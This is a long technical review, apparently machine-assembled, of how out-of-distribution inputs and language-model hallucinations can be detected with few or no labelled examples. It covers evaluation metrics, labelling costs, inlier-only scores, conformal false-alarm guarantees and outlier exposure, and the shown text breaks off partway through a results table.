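# Detecting outliers and model errors without hand-labelled examples of them: methods, evidence and limits

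## What counts as an outlier or an error, and what would it cost to label them?

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that are unlike a machine-learning model's training data. Hallucination detection means recognising false or unsupported statements in text that a language model writes. Both are useful because a model usually produces an answer even when it has no grounds for one. A warning lets the surrounding system abstain, fall back on a safer option or refer the case to a person.

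The direct way to build such a detector is to collect thousands of outliers or falsehoods, have people label them, and train a classifier on the labels. Good labels are scarce, for reasons that differ somewhat between images and text, so much research tries to use few or none.

### Two detection tasks

A classifier trained on ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, assigns every picture to one of those classes, even if the picture belongs to none of them. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) showed ResNet-50, a widely used image network, a photograph of a flying fox (a large fruit bat that isn't among the 1,000 classes), and it classified the photograph as "squirrel monkey".

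ResNet-50's confidence in that answer was low, so a simple confidence check would have flagged it, but such checks are not reliable. Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, describes an object detector trained on driving scenes that labelled a helicopter, with high confidence, as one of the object classes it was trained on.

An *inlier*, or in-distribution input, comes from the same distribution as the training data. An *outlier*, or out-of-distribution input, comes from a different distribution, which in image research mostly means a class absent from training. A detector computes a *detection score* for each input and compares it with a *threshold*. If higher scores mean stronger evidence of an outlier, the detector flags inputs above the threshold and accepts the rest. Raising the threshold then reduces false alarms but misses more outliers. No threshold can separate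 the two groups well if their scores overlap heavily.

Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) annotated real conversations with language models in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*. In one, a user asked whether an object falling from 100 metres hits the ground with the same energy that an object gains in rising to 100 metres. The model answered no, even though it gave the same formula for both energies (mass times gravity times height). This is a *hallucination*, a fluent statement by a language model that is false or that its source does not support. Ren and colleagues found hallucinations in 251 of 800 answers (31.4%), but the chats date from April to August 2023, so the rate describes the models of that year.

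*HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) frames hallucination detection like outlier detection. It assumes a distribution of truthful prompt-and-answer pairs, and the detector must decide whether a given pair comes from it. This lets researchers use methods from one field in the other. The parallel is loose, though, because a falsehood need not look unusual. In the falling-object example, both the question and the prose of the answer are ordinary.

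A classifier can also make errors on inputs that aren't outliers, such as mistaking one familiar breed of dog for another. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) therefore uses separate labels for whether the input is an outlier and whether the classifier got it wrong. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, arguing that many detectors measure how uncertain the classifier is, or how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal feature space, and that neither is the same as being an outlier. For example, a classifier can be unsure about a blurred photograph of a known animal even when the photograph is an inlier.

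Errors in text are harder to define. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, distinguish two criteria for hallucination that often share one name. Suppose the reference answer to a question is "Canberra" and the model replies "Canberra, which lies inland". Under *reference faithfulness*, an answer is a hallucination if it makes any claim the reference does not support, so this one counts even though the added remark is true. Under *factual correctness*, an answer is a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific claim that is untrue, so this one does not count. Faithfulness is often the right test when the model is summarising a given document, but it penalises correct elaboration on open questions with very short reference answers.

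Whether an error counts as a hallucination can also depend on how confidently it is stated. Under the annotation guidelines of *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a shared task on hallucination detection, an unsupported claim is a hallucination only if it is presented as fact, and a wrong answer given with hesitation or an "I don't know" is an ordinary error. The same detector can therefore score well on a text under one definition and poorly under another.

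### Four kinds of label

"Without labels" is a slippery phrase, because at least four different things go by the name of label.

*Class labels* identify what an inlier shows, such as a cat, a lorry or an orange. Image researchers often have many of these, and a detector that needs no labelled outliers may still depend on them heavily. *Outlier labels* mark an input as coming from outside the training distribution. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2023) describes training images with class labels and test images with an "OOD label" that records only whether each image is inside or outside that distribution. *Error labels* mark an output as wrong.

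*Validation labels* are outlier or error labels that developers use to choose settings or thresholds, but not for training. They are easy to overlook. HaloScope learns from unlabelled model answers, but Du and colleagues also used a small validation set of 100 labelled question-and-answer pairs to pick the network layer to read, the number of directions to keep and the cut-off for treating an answer as suspect.

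### Two scores and a base rate

Researchers mostly report two figures. *FPR95* is the share of outliers that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of inliers; lower is better. *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier scores higher than a randomly chosen inlier, with half credit for ties:

AUROC = Pr(S_out > S_in) + ½ Pr(S_out = S_in)

A detector that guesses gets 50%, and a perfect one 100%. AUROC needs no threshold, which is much of its appeal.

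Studies define FPR95 in different ways. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) defines it as above but notes that other studies set the threshold to catch 95% of *outliers* and then report how many inliers they reject. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, attribute the inconsistency to disagreement over which group is the "positive" one, and point out that some papers don't specify this.

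The same authors report both figures for a detector called ODIN. They tested it on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used photographs of house numbers as outliers. AUROC was 89.9%, but with the threshold set to accept 95% of the inliers, the detector let through 50.9% of the house numbers.

Neither figure depends on how common outliers are, but in use this strongly affects how many of a detector's flags are correct. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are outliers, the threshold accepts 95% of inliers, and FPR95 is 20%. The detector then catches 80 of the 100 outliers, but it also rejects 5% of the 9,900 inliers, which makes 495 false alarms. About 14% of its flags (80 of 575) are correct.

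In general, if π is the share of outliers and F is FPR95, the share of correct flags (the *precision*) is

π(1 − F) / [π(1 − F) + 0.05(1 − π)]

With F held at 20%, only the first column below changes from row to row, and the rest follows.

| Share of outliers | Outliers caught, of 10,000 inputs | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
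| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |

The top row should be read with caution, because the test set that *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection* describes holds equal numbers of inliers and outliers. A detector can score very well on such a set and still raise many false alarms in practice, when outliers are rare. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) describes the same effect in tools that predict rare violence. At an AUROC of 0.70, flags are right about 70% of the time when half the cases are positive, but only about 10% of the time when 3% are. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall (the share of true cases caught) for rare events such as intrusions, but warns that these also mislead if the test set holds too many positives.

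A detector with a precision of 14% can still help a reviewer. Someone who reads the 575 flagged inputs finds 80 outliers, while 575 inputs picked at random would contain about six. But false alarms would have to fall from 5% of inliers to about 0.8% for half the flags to be right with the detector still catching 80 outliers.

### Why the labels are scarce

The simplest reason labelled outliers are hard to collect is that outliers are often rare. Where 1% of inputs are outliers, an annotator has to look through about 10,000 random inputs to find 100. Medical archives, however, can contain many abnormal cases. The training set of retinal photographs in *BenchReAD* (Lian, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) has 23,361 normal images and 16,388 abnormal ones. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) argues that industry can sometimes get labels with almost no extra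 work, because maintenance archives already record when a plant or server failed. But those archives are short, and the datasets the paper cites hold between 12 and 21 failure episodes each.

Then there is the judging. It sounds easy to say whether a photograph shows one of 1,000 known things, and it is not. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of a dozen or so collections that researchers were using as outliers for ImageNet-1K. In one of them, Places, 59.5% of the images in fact contained an ImageNet class; in another, Species, 57.0% did. Even the flying-fox photograph fails as an outlier, since there are oranges in the background and "orange" is one of the 1,000 classes. The three authors built a clean replacement of 5,879 images by looking at every one themselves, with recourse to dictionaries and Wikipedia. (A northern elephant seal counts as an outlier because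 it is not a sea lion. One way to tell is the ears.)

Text is harder still to label when the evidence is long. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026), annotators checked answers against source passages that averaged 9,300 characters and reached 94,000. After two rounds of training, the 18 annotators were individually right about 77% of the time. When two agreed, accuracy rose to 89%, so the team collected up to six votes per item.

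How much annotators agree depends heavily on the information they have. The usual measure is kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Source | What annotators judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | everyday chats, no reference answers | 0.59 |
| Valjakka and colleagues | short answers, with a reference and outside sources | 0.81 |
| *Halluscoring 2026* | answers, with verified solutions and evidence | 0.94 to 0.98 |

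The comparison is rough because the tasks differ in other ways and Ren and colleagues used a variant of kappa for three raters. Still, it fits the expectation that people agree about errors when someone has already established the truth.

The recorded costs of labelling are modest. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) gives an outside estimate of roughly $3,000 for marking the exact false passages in the question-answering part of RAGTruth, a hallucination dataset. Having the language model GPT-4o mark up the paper's own dataset cost $535. Any serious developer would be willing to pay $3,000 once, but they would have to pay again for each new domain, language and model.

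That recurring cost is highest for language models, because error labels describe a particular model's answers and a new version writes different ones. Du and colleagues note that labels need continual renewal as models and their outputs change. When Valjakka and colleagues put the same 300 questions to three small open models from 2024, the share of hallucinated answers ranged from 38.0% for Gemma-2-9B to 51.0% for Mistral-7B.

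The last reason, which no budget can remove, is that the set of possible outliers is unlimited, so a labelled collection can include only the ones somebody thought of. Du calls the space of potential outliers prohibitively large. Bitterwolf and colleagues concede that their 64 outlier classes are not a random choice, since there is no way to sample at random from all the concepts that might turn up.

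### Levels of supervision

The levels below rank methods by how much human labelling of outliers or errors they need, from least to most. The first four need similar amounts and differ mainly in what they use in place of those labels.

| Level | What the detector learns from |
|---|---|
| Inliers only | Normal examples, with or without class labels |
| Invented or borrowed outliers | Inliers, plus artificial outliers or real data from another source that plays their part |
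| Unlabelled mixtures | Inliers, plus "wild data" from deployment in which an unknown share π are outliers |
| Machine-written labels | Cases that another model has marked as right or wrong |
| A few human labels | A handful of marked outliers or errors, often beside much unmarked data |
| Full labelling | Human marks on normal and abnormal cases alike |

Papers use the established names for these levels inconsistently, so it is safer to check what data a method was trained on. In the benchmark by Lian and colleagues, "semi-supervised" means normal images plus unlabelled ones. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which compares 36 algorithms, uses the same word for methods that assume clean normal samples.

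Language-model detectors also differ in how much labelled data they need. According to *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), methods that use a second model as a judge or compare several answers to the same question may need no training for the task. Scores based on the model's uncertainty typically need some cases to set the threshold. A *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, needs a modest labelled set, and a fully fine-tuned detector needs far more.

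More labelling usually improves accuracy on familiar cases. Yao and colleagues find that even a few labelled outliers can help, and that the choice of method matters most when labels are scarcest. But the improvement does not extend equally to every kind of case. In the retinal benchmark, DRA, the detector with full labelling, had the best AUROC of the existing methods on four of five test sets. At a threshold that passed 90.3% of normal images in one of those sets, it detected 95.0% of cases of diabetic retinopathy, which was in its training data, but 32.7% of macular holes, which were absent from that data. PatchCore, which had learned from normal images alone, had a higher AUROC than DRA on macular holes.

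## What can a detector learn from normal examples alone?

PatchCore can flag a macular hole without any example of one because it compares each new image with images of normal retinas. Training only on normal examples avoids bias towards a particular collection of outliers, but provides no information about which departures from normal matter. A new camera and a new disease can both move an image away from the training data. Performance therefore depends heavily on whether the detector measures this departure in a classifier's outputs or internal features, or in a probability model of the data.

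### Four scores from an ordinary classifier

A classifier with K classes computes one number per class, the *logit* z_k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The *maximum softmax probability* is the highest probability a classifier assigns to any class for a given input. A detector can flag inputs for which it is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this method as a baseline in 2016, and it remains popular because it needs no retraining and almost no computation.

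Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so they discard the logits' overall level. Suppose a network with three classes produces the logits (4, 1, 0) for one input. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the top probability is 54.6/58.3, or about 0.94. If a second input produces (8, 5, 4), every logit is higher by 4 and every exponential grows by the same factor. The top probability is still 0.94, although the network responded much more strongly to the second input.

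The *energy score*, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps the overall size of the logits:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The energy is about −4.07 for the first set of logits and −8.07 for the second. Higher energy counts as evidence of an outlier, so a threshold of −6 would flag the first input and accept the second. This helps only if outliers produce smaller logits, which they often do, although ordinary training doesn't ensure it.

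Two other scores use the network's *features*, the list of numbers φ(x) that its last hidden layer passes on for classification. For the *Mahalanobis distance*, the developer computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The squared distance to class c is

d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

and the detection score is the smallest d_c(x) over all classes. The covariance matters because the same displacement can be ordinary in one direction and extraordinary in another. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. An input 3 units from the class mean along the first feature is one standard deviation away, for a squared distance of 1. An input only 2 units away along the second is four standard deviations out, for a squared distance of 16. Straight-line distance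 would rank them the other way round.

The *nearest-neighbour distance* does not use class means. The developer stores the features of the training examples, and the score is the distance from φ(x) to the k-th closest of them. Choosing k above 1 stops a single odd training image from making its surroundings look normal. The method can handle classes that form irregular clouds, but it requires storing and searching the training features. PatchCore applies it to small image patches, so one unfamiliar patch can be enough to flag an otherwise normal image.

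Both distances are sensitive to how the network scales its features. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025), the Mahalanobis distance worked on small image sets but was unstable on ImageNet until later researchers fixed much of the problem by rescaling every feature vector to length one.

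A detector can also use more than the last layer. *RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) recorded the range of values each neuron takes on normal data, leaving out the extreme 1% at each end, and scored a new input by counting the neurons outside their range. On 12 sets of tabular data, its weakest version averaged an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.76 for the best of 18 stand-alone detectors. Part of that advantage probably comes from the underlying classifier's class labels, which the stand-alone detectors lacked.

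### Features learned without class labels

*Self-supervised* training replaces class labels with a task whose answers a program can generate. In rotation prediction, the program rotates each inlier photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network learns to identify the angle. If the photographs show horses, the network has to recognise heads, legs and the ground. A photograph of something else may lack these cues, which makes the network less confident about the angle. The detector can use this lower confidence as its score. The task is a poor choice for objects with no natural upright position, such as washers seen from above.

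*Contrastive learning* begins with two altered copies of the same image, typically made by cropping it and changing its colours. The network learns to give the two copies similar features and to give different images dissimilar ones. If z and z⁺ are the features of the two copies, sim is their similarity and τ is a constant, the usual loss is

−log [ exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σ_z′ exp(sim(z, z′)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over z⁺ and the copies of all other images in the batch. The loss is small when z is much closer to its partner than to everything else.

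CSI, a method that Tack and colleagues published in 2020, treats a rotated copy of an image as a different image and pushes its features away from those of the original, so the rotated copies act as artificial anomalies. At test time, CSI combines a new image's similarity to its closest training example with the length of its feature vector. Both values tend to be low for unfamiliar images.

Contrastive features can expose outliers that a classifier's features miss. A network trained only to separate cats from trucks can discard every detail that doesn't help with that. A contrastive network has to tell one cat photograph from another, so it keeps more detail, some of which may distinguish an unfamiliar animal. But the choice of alterations builds in assumptions about what counts as abnormal. A CSI detector that treats rotation as abnormal, for example, would raise false alarms in a factory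 where good parts arrive at any angle. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that contrastive models need large, varied datasets and are sensitive to which examples they push apart.

Many recent detectors take their features from large networks pretrained by self-supervision on huge image collections. These collections probably contain many of the classes that later serve as outliers. Such a detector needs no outlier labels, but strictly speaking it does not learn from inliers alone.

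### Why low probability is not the same as being an outlier

Modelling the inliers' probability density p(x) directly and flagging inputs where it is low can fail badly, although it seems more principled. In 2018 Nalisnick and colleagues found that generative models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. A common explanation is that house-number images are smoother and simpler, and simple images can have high density under a model that was not trained on them.

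The geometry of high-dimensional space alone can give an outlier a higher likelihood than normal examples. A standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, yet almost every sample lies about 32 units away from it. An input at the origin would therefore have a higher likelihood than any normal example, even though it resembles none of them.

Le Lan and Dinh showed that even a perfect density model cannot guarantee that outliers will be detected, because density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides between 1 and 2 centimetres, and the density of side lengths s is s/1.5. The largest cubes then have twice the density of the smallest (1.33 against 0.67). If the same cubes are described by volume, V = s³, the change of variables divides the density by 3s², and the largest cubes have half the density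 of the smallest (0.11 against 0.22). Pixel values are also only one choice of coordinates among many, so low density in pixel space does not by itself show that an image is abnormal.

A ratio of two densities avoids this problem because the change of variables multiplies both by the same factor. Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that the likelihood ratio is a principled method for this task and more than a patch. But computing p(x | outlier)/p(x | inlier) requires a model of the outliers, or at least a stand-in for one, which the inliers don't provide.

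Li and colleagues give an example in which a worse density model makes a better detector. The inliers are normally distributed with mean 0 and the outliers with mean 2, both with variance 1. The correct inlier model flags values far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A model that wrongly places the inliers' mean far below 0 flags only the largest values, and it reaches 92.1% because the outliers happen to be larger on average.

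The same thing happened with real features. Li and colleagues fitted normal distributions to ResNet-50's ImageNet features, and detection improved steadily as they deliberately worsened the fit by moving the covariance towards the identity matrix. They also found that a diffusion model, the type of system behind many image generators, could fail severely when they used its training loss as a detection score.

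Reconstruction error has a similar weakness. An *autoencoder* compresses an input and then rebuilds it, and this method assumes that it will rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly. Hinkamp and colleagues trained an autoencoder on ImageNet images and tested it on astronomical photographs. Its AUROC was 0.19, so it usually ranked the astronomical images as more normal than the ImageNet ones, probably because large areas of black sky are easy to rebuild.

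### Turning a score into a false-alarm guarantee

Whatever the score, inliers can calibrate it. *Conformal* outlier detection sets aside n inliers that had no part in training the detector and computes their scores S_1, …, S_n. A new input with score S, where higher means more suspicious, gets the p-value

p = (1 + number of reference scores S_i ≥ S) / (n + 1)

Suppose two of 99 reference inliers score at least as high as the new input. Then p = (1 + 2)/100 = 0.03. The detector flags the input if the permitted false-alarm rate α is 5%, and accepts it if α is 1%.

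The guarantee comes from counting ranks. If the new input is an inlier, it and the 99 reference cases are 100 independent draws from one distribution, so each is equally likely to have any rank. The new input therefore has at most a 5% chance of scoring in the top five. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) state the general result in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*: for an inlier, the probability that p ≤ α is at most α. The argument assumes nothing about the data's shape or the detector's quality, but it does assume that inliers in use still come from the reference distribution, so a new camera can invalidate the guarantee. The guarantee also holds on average over possible reference sets, so one unlucky set can give a somewhat higher false-alarm rate.

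The guarantee does not limit how many outliers the detector misses. A random number generator used as the detector would still have a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, but it would catch only about 5% of outliers, while a good detector at the same setting might catch 90%. No check on the reference inliers can reveal this difference, because the miss rate depends on the scores of outliers and the reference set contains none.

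Inliers can nevertheless help with the low precision that rare outliers cause. Bates and colleagues proved in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2023) that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit the expected share of flags that are false, remains valid with conformal p-values. For m inputs and a limit q, the procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most qk/m, and flags those k inputs. For the procedure to flag 80 of 10,000 inputs with q at 10%, the 80th smallest p-value must be 0.0008 or less. With n reference inliers, no p-value can be below 1/(n + 1), so n must be at least 1,249. A weak detector will rarely produce p-values that small, so the procedure will flag few inputs or none. The limit on false flags will still hold, but the procedure will miss outliers.

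### When the reference set contains outliers

Reference sets usually contain some unnoticed outliers. A bank's archive of legitimate payments, for example, may include undetected frauds. This usually leads to fewer false alarms, because unnoticed outliers tend to have high scores, which raise the p-values of new inputs and make the detector less likely to flag any of them.

Three of the 99 reference cases in the earlier example might be hidden outliers with very high scores. If a new outlier scores below those three and one of the 96 true inliers, but above the other 95, its p-value is 5/100, or 0.05. Without the hidden outliers in the reference set, it would be 2/97, or about 0.02. At α = 3%, the contamination would make the detector miss an outlier it would otherwise have flagged.

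Bashari and colleagues quantify the effect. With n₀ inliers and n₁ outliers in the reference set, an inlier's chance of a false alarm is at most

α − [n₁/(n₀ + 1)] × (1 − α − F)

where F is the expected share of the hidden outliers that score at or below the detector's threshold. If F is less than 1 − α, as it is when outliers generally score higher than inliers, the false-alarm rate falls below its target. Take 950 inliers, 50 outliers that all outscore them, and α = 2%. The threshold then sits among the outliers, F is 0.62, and the bound drops to about 0.1%. If the detector is so poor that outliers score *lower* than inliers, the correction changes sign and false alarms can exceed α.

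The loss of detections can be large. Bashari and colleagues ran experiments with CIFAR-10 as the inliers and six other image collections as outliers. They contaminated both the training and reference data and aimed for a 1% false-alarm rate. The table compares the standard method with an ideal version whose reference set contains only the true inliers.

| Outliers in the data | False-alarm rate of the standard method | Outliers caught with a clean reference set, relative to the standard method |
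|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.17 times as many |
| 3% | 0.5% | 1.55 times as many |
| 5% | 0.4% | 1.96 times as many |

Deleting the highest-scoring reference cases without checking them is unsafe because some are inliers. At 5% contamination, it raised the false-alarm rate to 3.6%, more than three times the target. Having a person check the 50 highest-scoring cases and removing only the confirmed outliers kept the rate at 0.8%. It also recovered most of the lost detections, giving 1.79 times as many as the standard method. Using the same 50 labels to build a random reference set detected no outliers, because the lowest p-value that 50 cases can give is about 2%, which is above the target.

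Contaminated "normal" data can also distort research results. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) audited a detector for scanned documents that measures how a network's features move when parts of the network are switched off. Its AUROC was 0.326, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The test treated memos as outliers, but the training data included memos as a class, so the detector had correctly learned that they were normal. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC on memos rose to 0.911. An AUROC well below 0.5 is therefore a reason to check the benchmark as well as the detector.

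### Image and industrial benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Inlier-only detectors do very well on some image benchmarks and badly on others. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 scores on eight image classifiers. The figures below are for EVA02-L, the most accurate classifier, with ImageNet-1K as the inliers. Each figure comes from whichever of the 21 scores did best on that measure and set.

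| Outlier set | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| NINCO, the clean set by Bitterwolf and colleagues | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | 96.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 84.2% |

Rozumnyi and colleagues built the hardest set from labelling errors in ImageNet. An earlier re-annotation project had left 2,597 validation images without a class. Annotators examined each one using a language model's description and reverse image search, and kept the 655 that clearly showed something outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray.

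These images once got past human checkers, so the 65% miss rate applies to close lookalikes and is little guide to performance on ordinary unfamiliar inputs. But the table's results are also optimistic, because choosing the best of 21 scores for each set requires labelled outliers. Larger networks help only a little. The lowest miss rate for any of the eight classifiers on the new set was 64.4%, from a network with 6.7 billion parameters, about 22 times as many as EVA02-L. ResNet-50, a much older design, had a miss rate of 80.2%.

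Industrial inspection suits inlier-only methods better because factories produce many near-identical good parts. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) still describes MVTec AD as the standard benchmark. The benchmark has 15 object and texture categories, each with its own detection task and a training set of between 60 normal images (toothbrushes) and 391 (hazelnuts). The original PatchCore reached an AUROC of up to 99.6% on MVTec AD in 2021, which left little room for higher scores.

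Researchers have responded with larger and harder datasets. *MambaADv2* (2026) calls Real-IAD the largest industrial benchmark so far, with about 150,000 images in 30 categories, compared with 5,354 in MVTec AD. MVTec AD 2 (2025) adds difficulties such as transparent objects and changes in lighting. None of the methods its creators tested reached an average of 60% on a measure of how well a detector outlines the defective region.

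Specialised image collections fall somewhere in between. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studies classifiers trained on a single domain. It distinguishes between outliers from outside that domain, such as a holiday photograph shown to a chest X-ray system, and unfamiliar classes within it, such as a disease the system was not taught. Retraining ResNet-50 with guidance from a second "teacher" network cut the Mahalanobis detector's FPR95 on out-of-domain outliers from 25.6% to 13.9%. Used alone, the teacher missed 1.1% of those outliers but 81.2% of the in-domain ones. The paper describes in-domain detection as largely unsolved, and in many applications it matters more than out-of-domain detection.

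No single score is best in every setting. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that for convolutional networks, an older family of image models, scores based on the margin between classes did best on outliers close to the training classes, while scores based on feature geometry became more competitive on more distant ones. For fine-tuned vision transformers, a newer family, scores based on reconstruction usually did best. They also cite Krumpl and colleagues, who tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training recipe and found that no detector was best for all of them.

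This creates a practical problem, because picking the best score seems to require outliers. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier partly solve it. They measured how tightly a classifier's features cluster by class, using only training data, and used those measurements to predict a shortlist of suitable scores. The predictor needs no outliers for a new classifier, although it learned from past benchmark results that used labelled outliers. Those results came from one network design. On another design, the predictor's average shortfall from the best available score was 55 to 80% smaller than the shortfall from always using the strongest single score.

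Tuning a detector on known outliers can look far more useful than it is. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, started with a score that has nothing to tune:

S(x) = log min_c d_c(x) − log Var_c d_c(x)

One outlier score combines the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class with the variance of the distances to all classes. It is high for an input that is far from every class and about equally far from each. This score was compared with a linear detector fitted directly to outliers. The fitted detector was tested on new images from the same outlier collection and on a collection not used in the fitting.

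| Average AUROC | ImageNet-1K | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers used | 89.1% | 80.8% |
| Fitted to outliers, tested on the same collection | 98.9% | 94.5% |
| Fitted to outliers, tested on an unseen collection | 91.7% | 74.7% |

On ImageNet, about three quarters of the fitted detector's apparent gain disappeared when the outliers came from a new source. On CIFAR-100, the detector ended up worse than the score that had used no outliers. It had mostly learned to recognise particular collections of outliers. Choosing one constant on a designated validation set, as researchers commonly do, did not inflate the results this way.

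### Do these detectors measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues attribute the weakness of both feature distance and classifier uncertainty to training, which rewards a classifier for separating the known classes from each other but not for learning features that would separate those classes from everything else.

A network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks illustrates the feature problem. It represented dogs almost exactly as it represented cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the inliers with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Uncertainty is also an unreliable sign of an outlier. Classifiers are unsure about ImageNet photographs that show several known classes, although these are inliers, and the AUROC for telling them from true outliers was only about 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which are outliers, as about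 inliers.

Some of the lost performance comes from information that the features lack, and some from not knowing which features to use. To separate the two, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled inlier and outlier features and treated its remaining error as unavoidable, although a more flexible classifier might do better. Even with features from a very large self-supervised network, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, the linear classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 percentage points below perfect. They then restricted the Mahalanobis detector to the feature directions that best separated a given outlier set from the inliers. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but directions that suited one outlier set made detection worse on others.

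Later results especially support the second half of that diagnosis. Lee and Kang's fitted detector reached 98.9% on familiar outlier collections, so the ImageNet features held nearly all the information needed to recognise them. Rozumnyi and colleagues found the same with SigLIP2-g, a model that matches images to text. It missed 71.8% of the outliers in their new set when given only the names of the 1,000 known classes, but 6.0% when also given the correct names of the outlier classes. The model could already represent the differences between the outliers and the known classes, but the known class names alone didn't specify which differences to use.

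Balachandran replies to Li and colleagues and mostly agrees. After correcting the memo error, Balachandran tested 19 settings with images, text and documents. A linear classifier with outlier labels separated outliers from normal examples with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without labels matched it. In one text test, where the unfamiliar class was a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware, the label-free detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while the classifier with labels scored 0.88. Balachandran's main qualification is that some reported failures come from faulty benchmarks, which researchers can repair, rather than from a limit on detection.

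The critique shows that detectors trained only on inliers aren't guaranteed to work in general, but the results on NINCO and on factory parts show that they can still be useful. They work when the features that separate the known classes, or that describe a normal part, also distinguish inliers from the outliers that occur in use. A developer can often judge whether that is plausible for bottles on a production line, but this is much harder to judge for a system that has to handle anything a camera might record.

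*Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that a safety monitor should be judged by whether it discards wrong predictions rather than by whether it detects unusual inputs, since a classifier can be right about an unusual input and wrong about a familiar one. By that standard, it makes sense to measure uncertainty about the class. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple scores based on the classifier's probabilities best detected misclassified inliers for both of the network families they tested.

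## Can artificial or borrowed outliers replace real ones?

The likelihood ratio that Zhang and Wischik recommend requires a model of the outliers. One way to build this model without real outliers is to train it on stand-ins. These can be *auxiliary outliers*, which are real data borrowed from another source, or *synthetic outliers*, which a program generates. Neither kind needs hand labelling, because the source of each example is already known.

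Suppose a classifier learns to separate equal numbers of inliers, with density p, and stand-ins, with density q. The best possible classifier gives an input x the outlier probability

q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

which rises with the ratio q(x)/p(x). The detector therefore measures how much more x looks like the stand-ins than like the inliers, and its value against real outliers depends on the choice of q. The neutral choice is uniform noise over the whole input space. In 2005 Steinwart and colleagues showed that a classifier trained against such noise will, with enough data, find the regions where the inliers' density is low. But filling a high-dimensional space takes an impractical amount of noise, and low density is an unreliable sign of an outlier anyway. Later methods use more specific stand-ins.

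### Borrowing outliers from other datasets

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fine-tuned ordinary classifiers with the help of a second dataset from outside their classes. The training loss has two parts:

E_in[−log f_y(x)] + λ E_aux[−(1/K) Σ_k log f_k(x′)]

Here f_k is the probability that the classifier gives to class k, out of K classes. The first part is the usual loss on labelled inliers. The second part applies to auxiliary outliers x′ and is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability, 1/K. The constant λ sets the weight of this second part. If a three-class network gives an auxiliary image the probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the second part is about 2.03, compared with 1.10 for equal probabilities. Training therefore makes the network less confident about such images, and the maximum softmax probability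 becomes a better detection score.

The 2018 experiments tested each classifier on several collections that were separate from the auxiliary data. The table gives average AUROC because the paper measures FPR95 at a fixed share of outliers caught, not a fixed share of inliers accepted.

| Inliers | Auxiliary outliers | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images (web pictures) | 89.3% | 97.8% |
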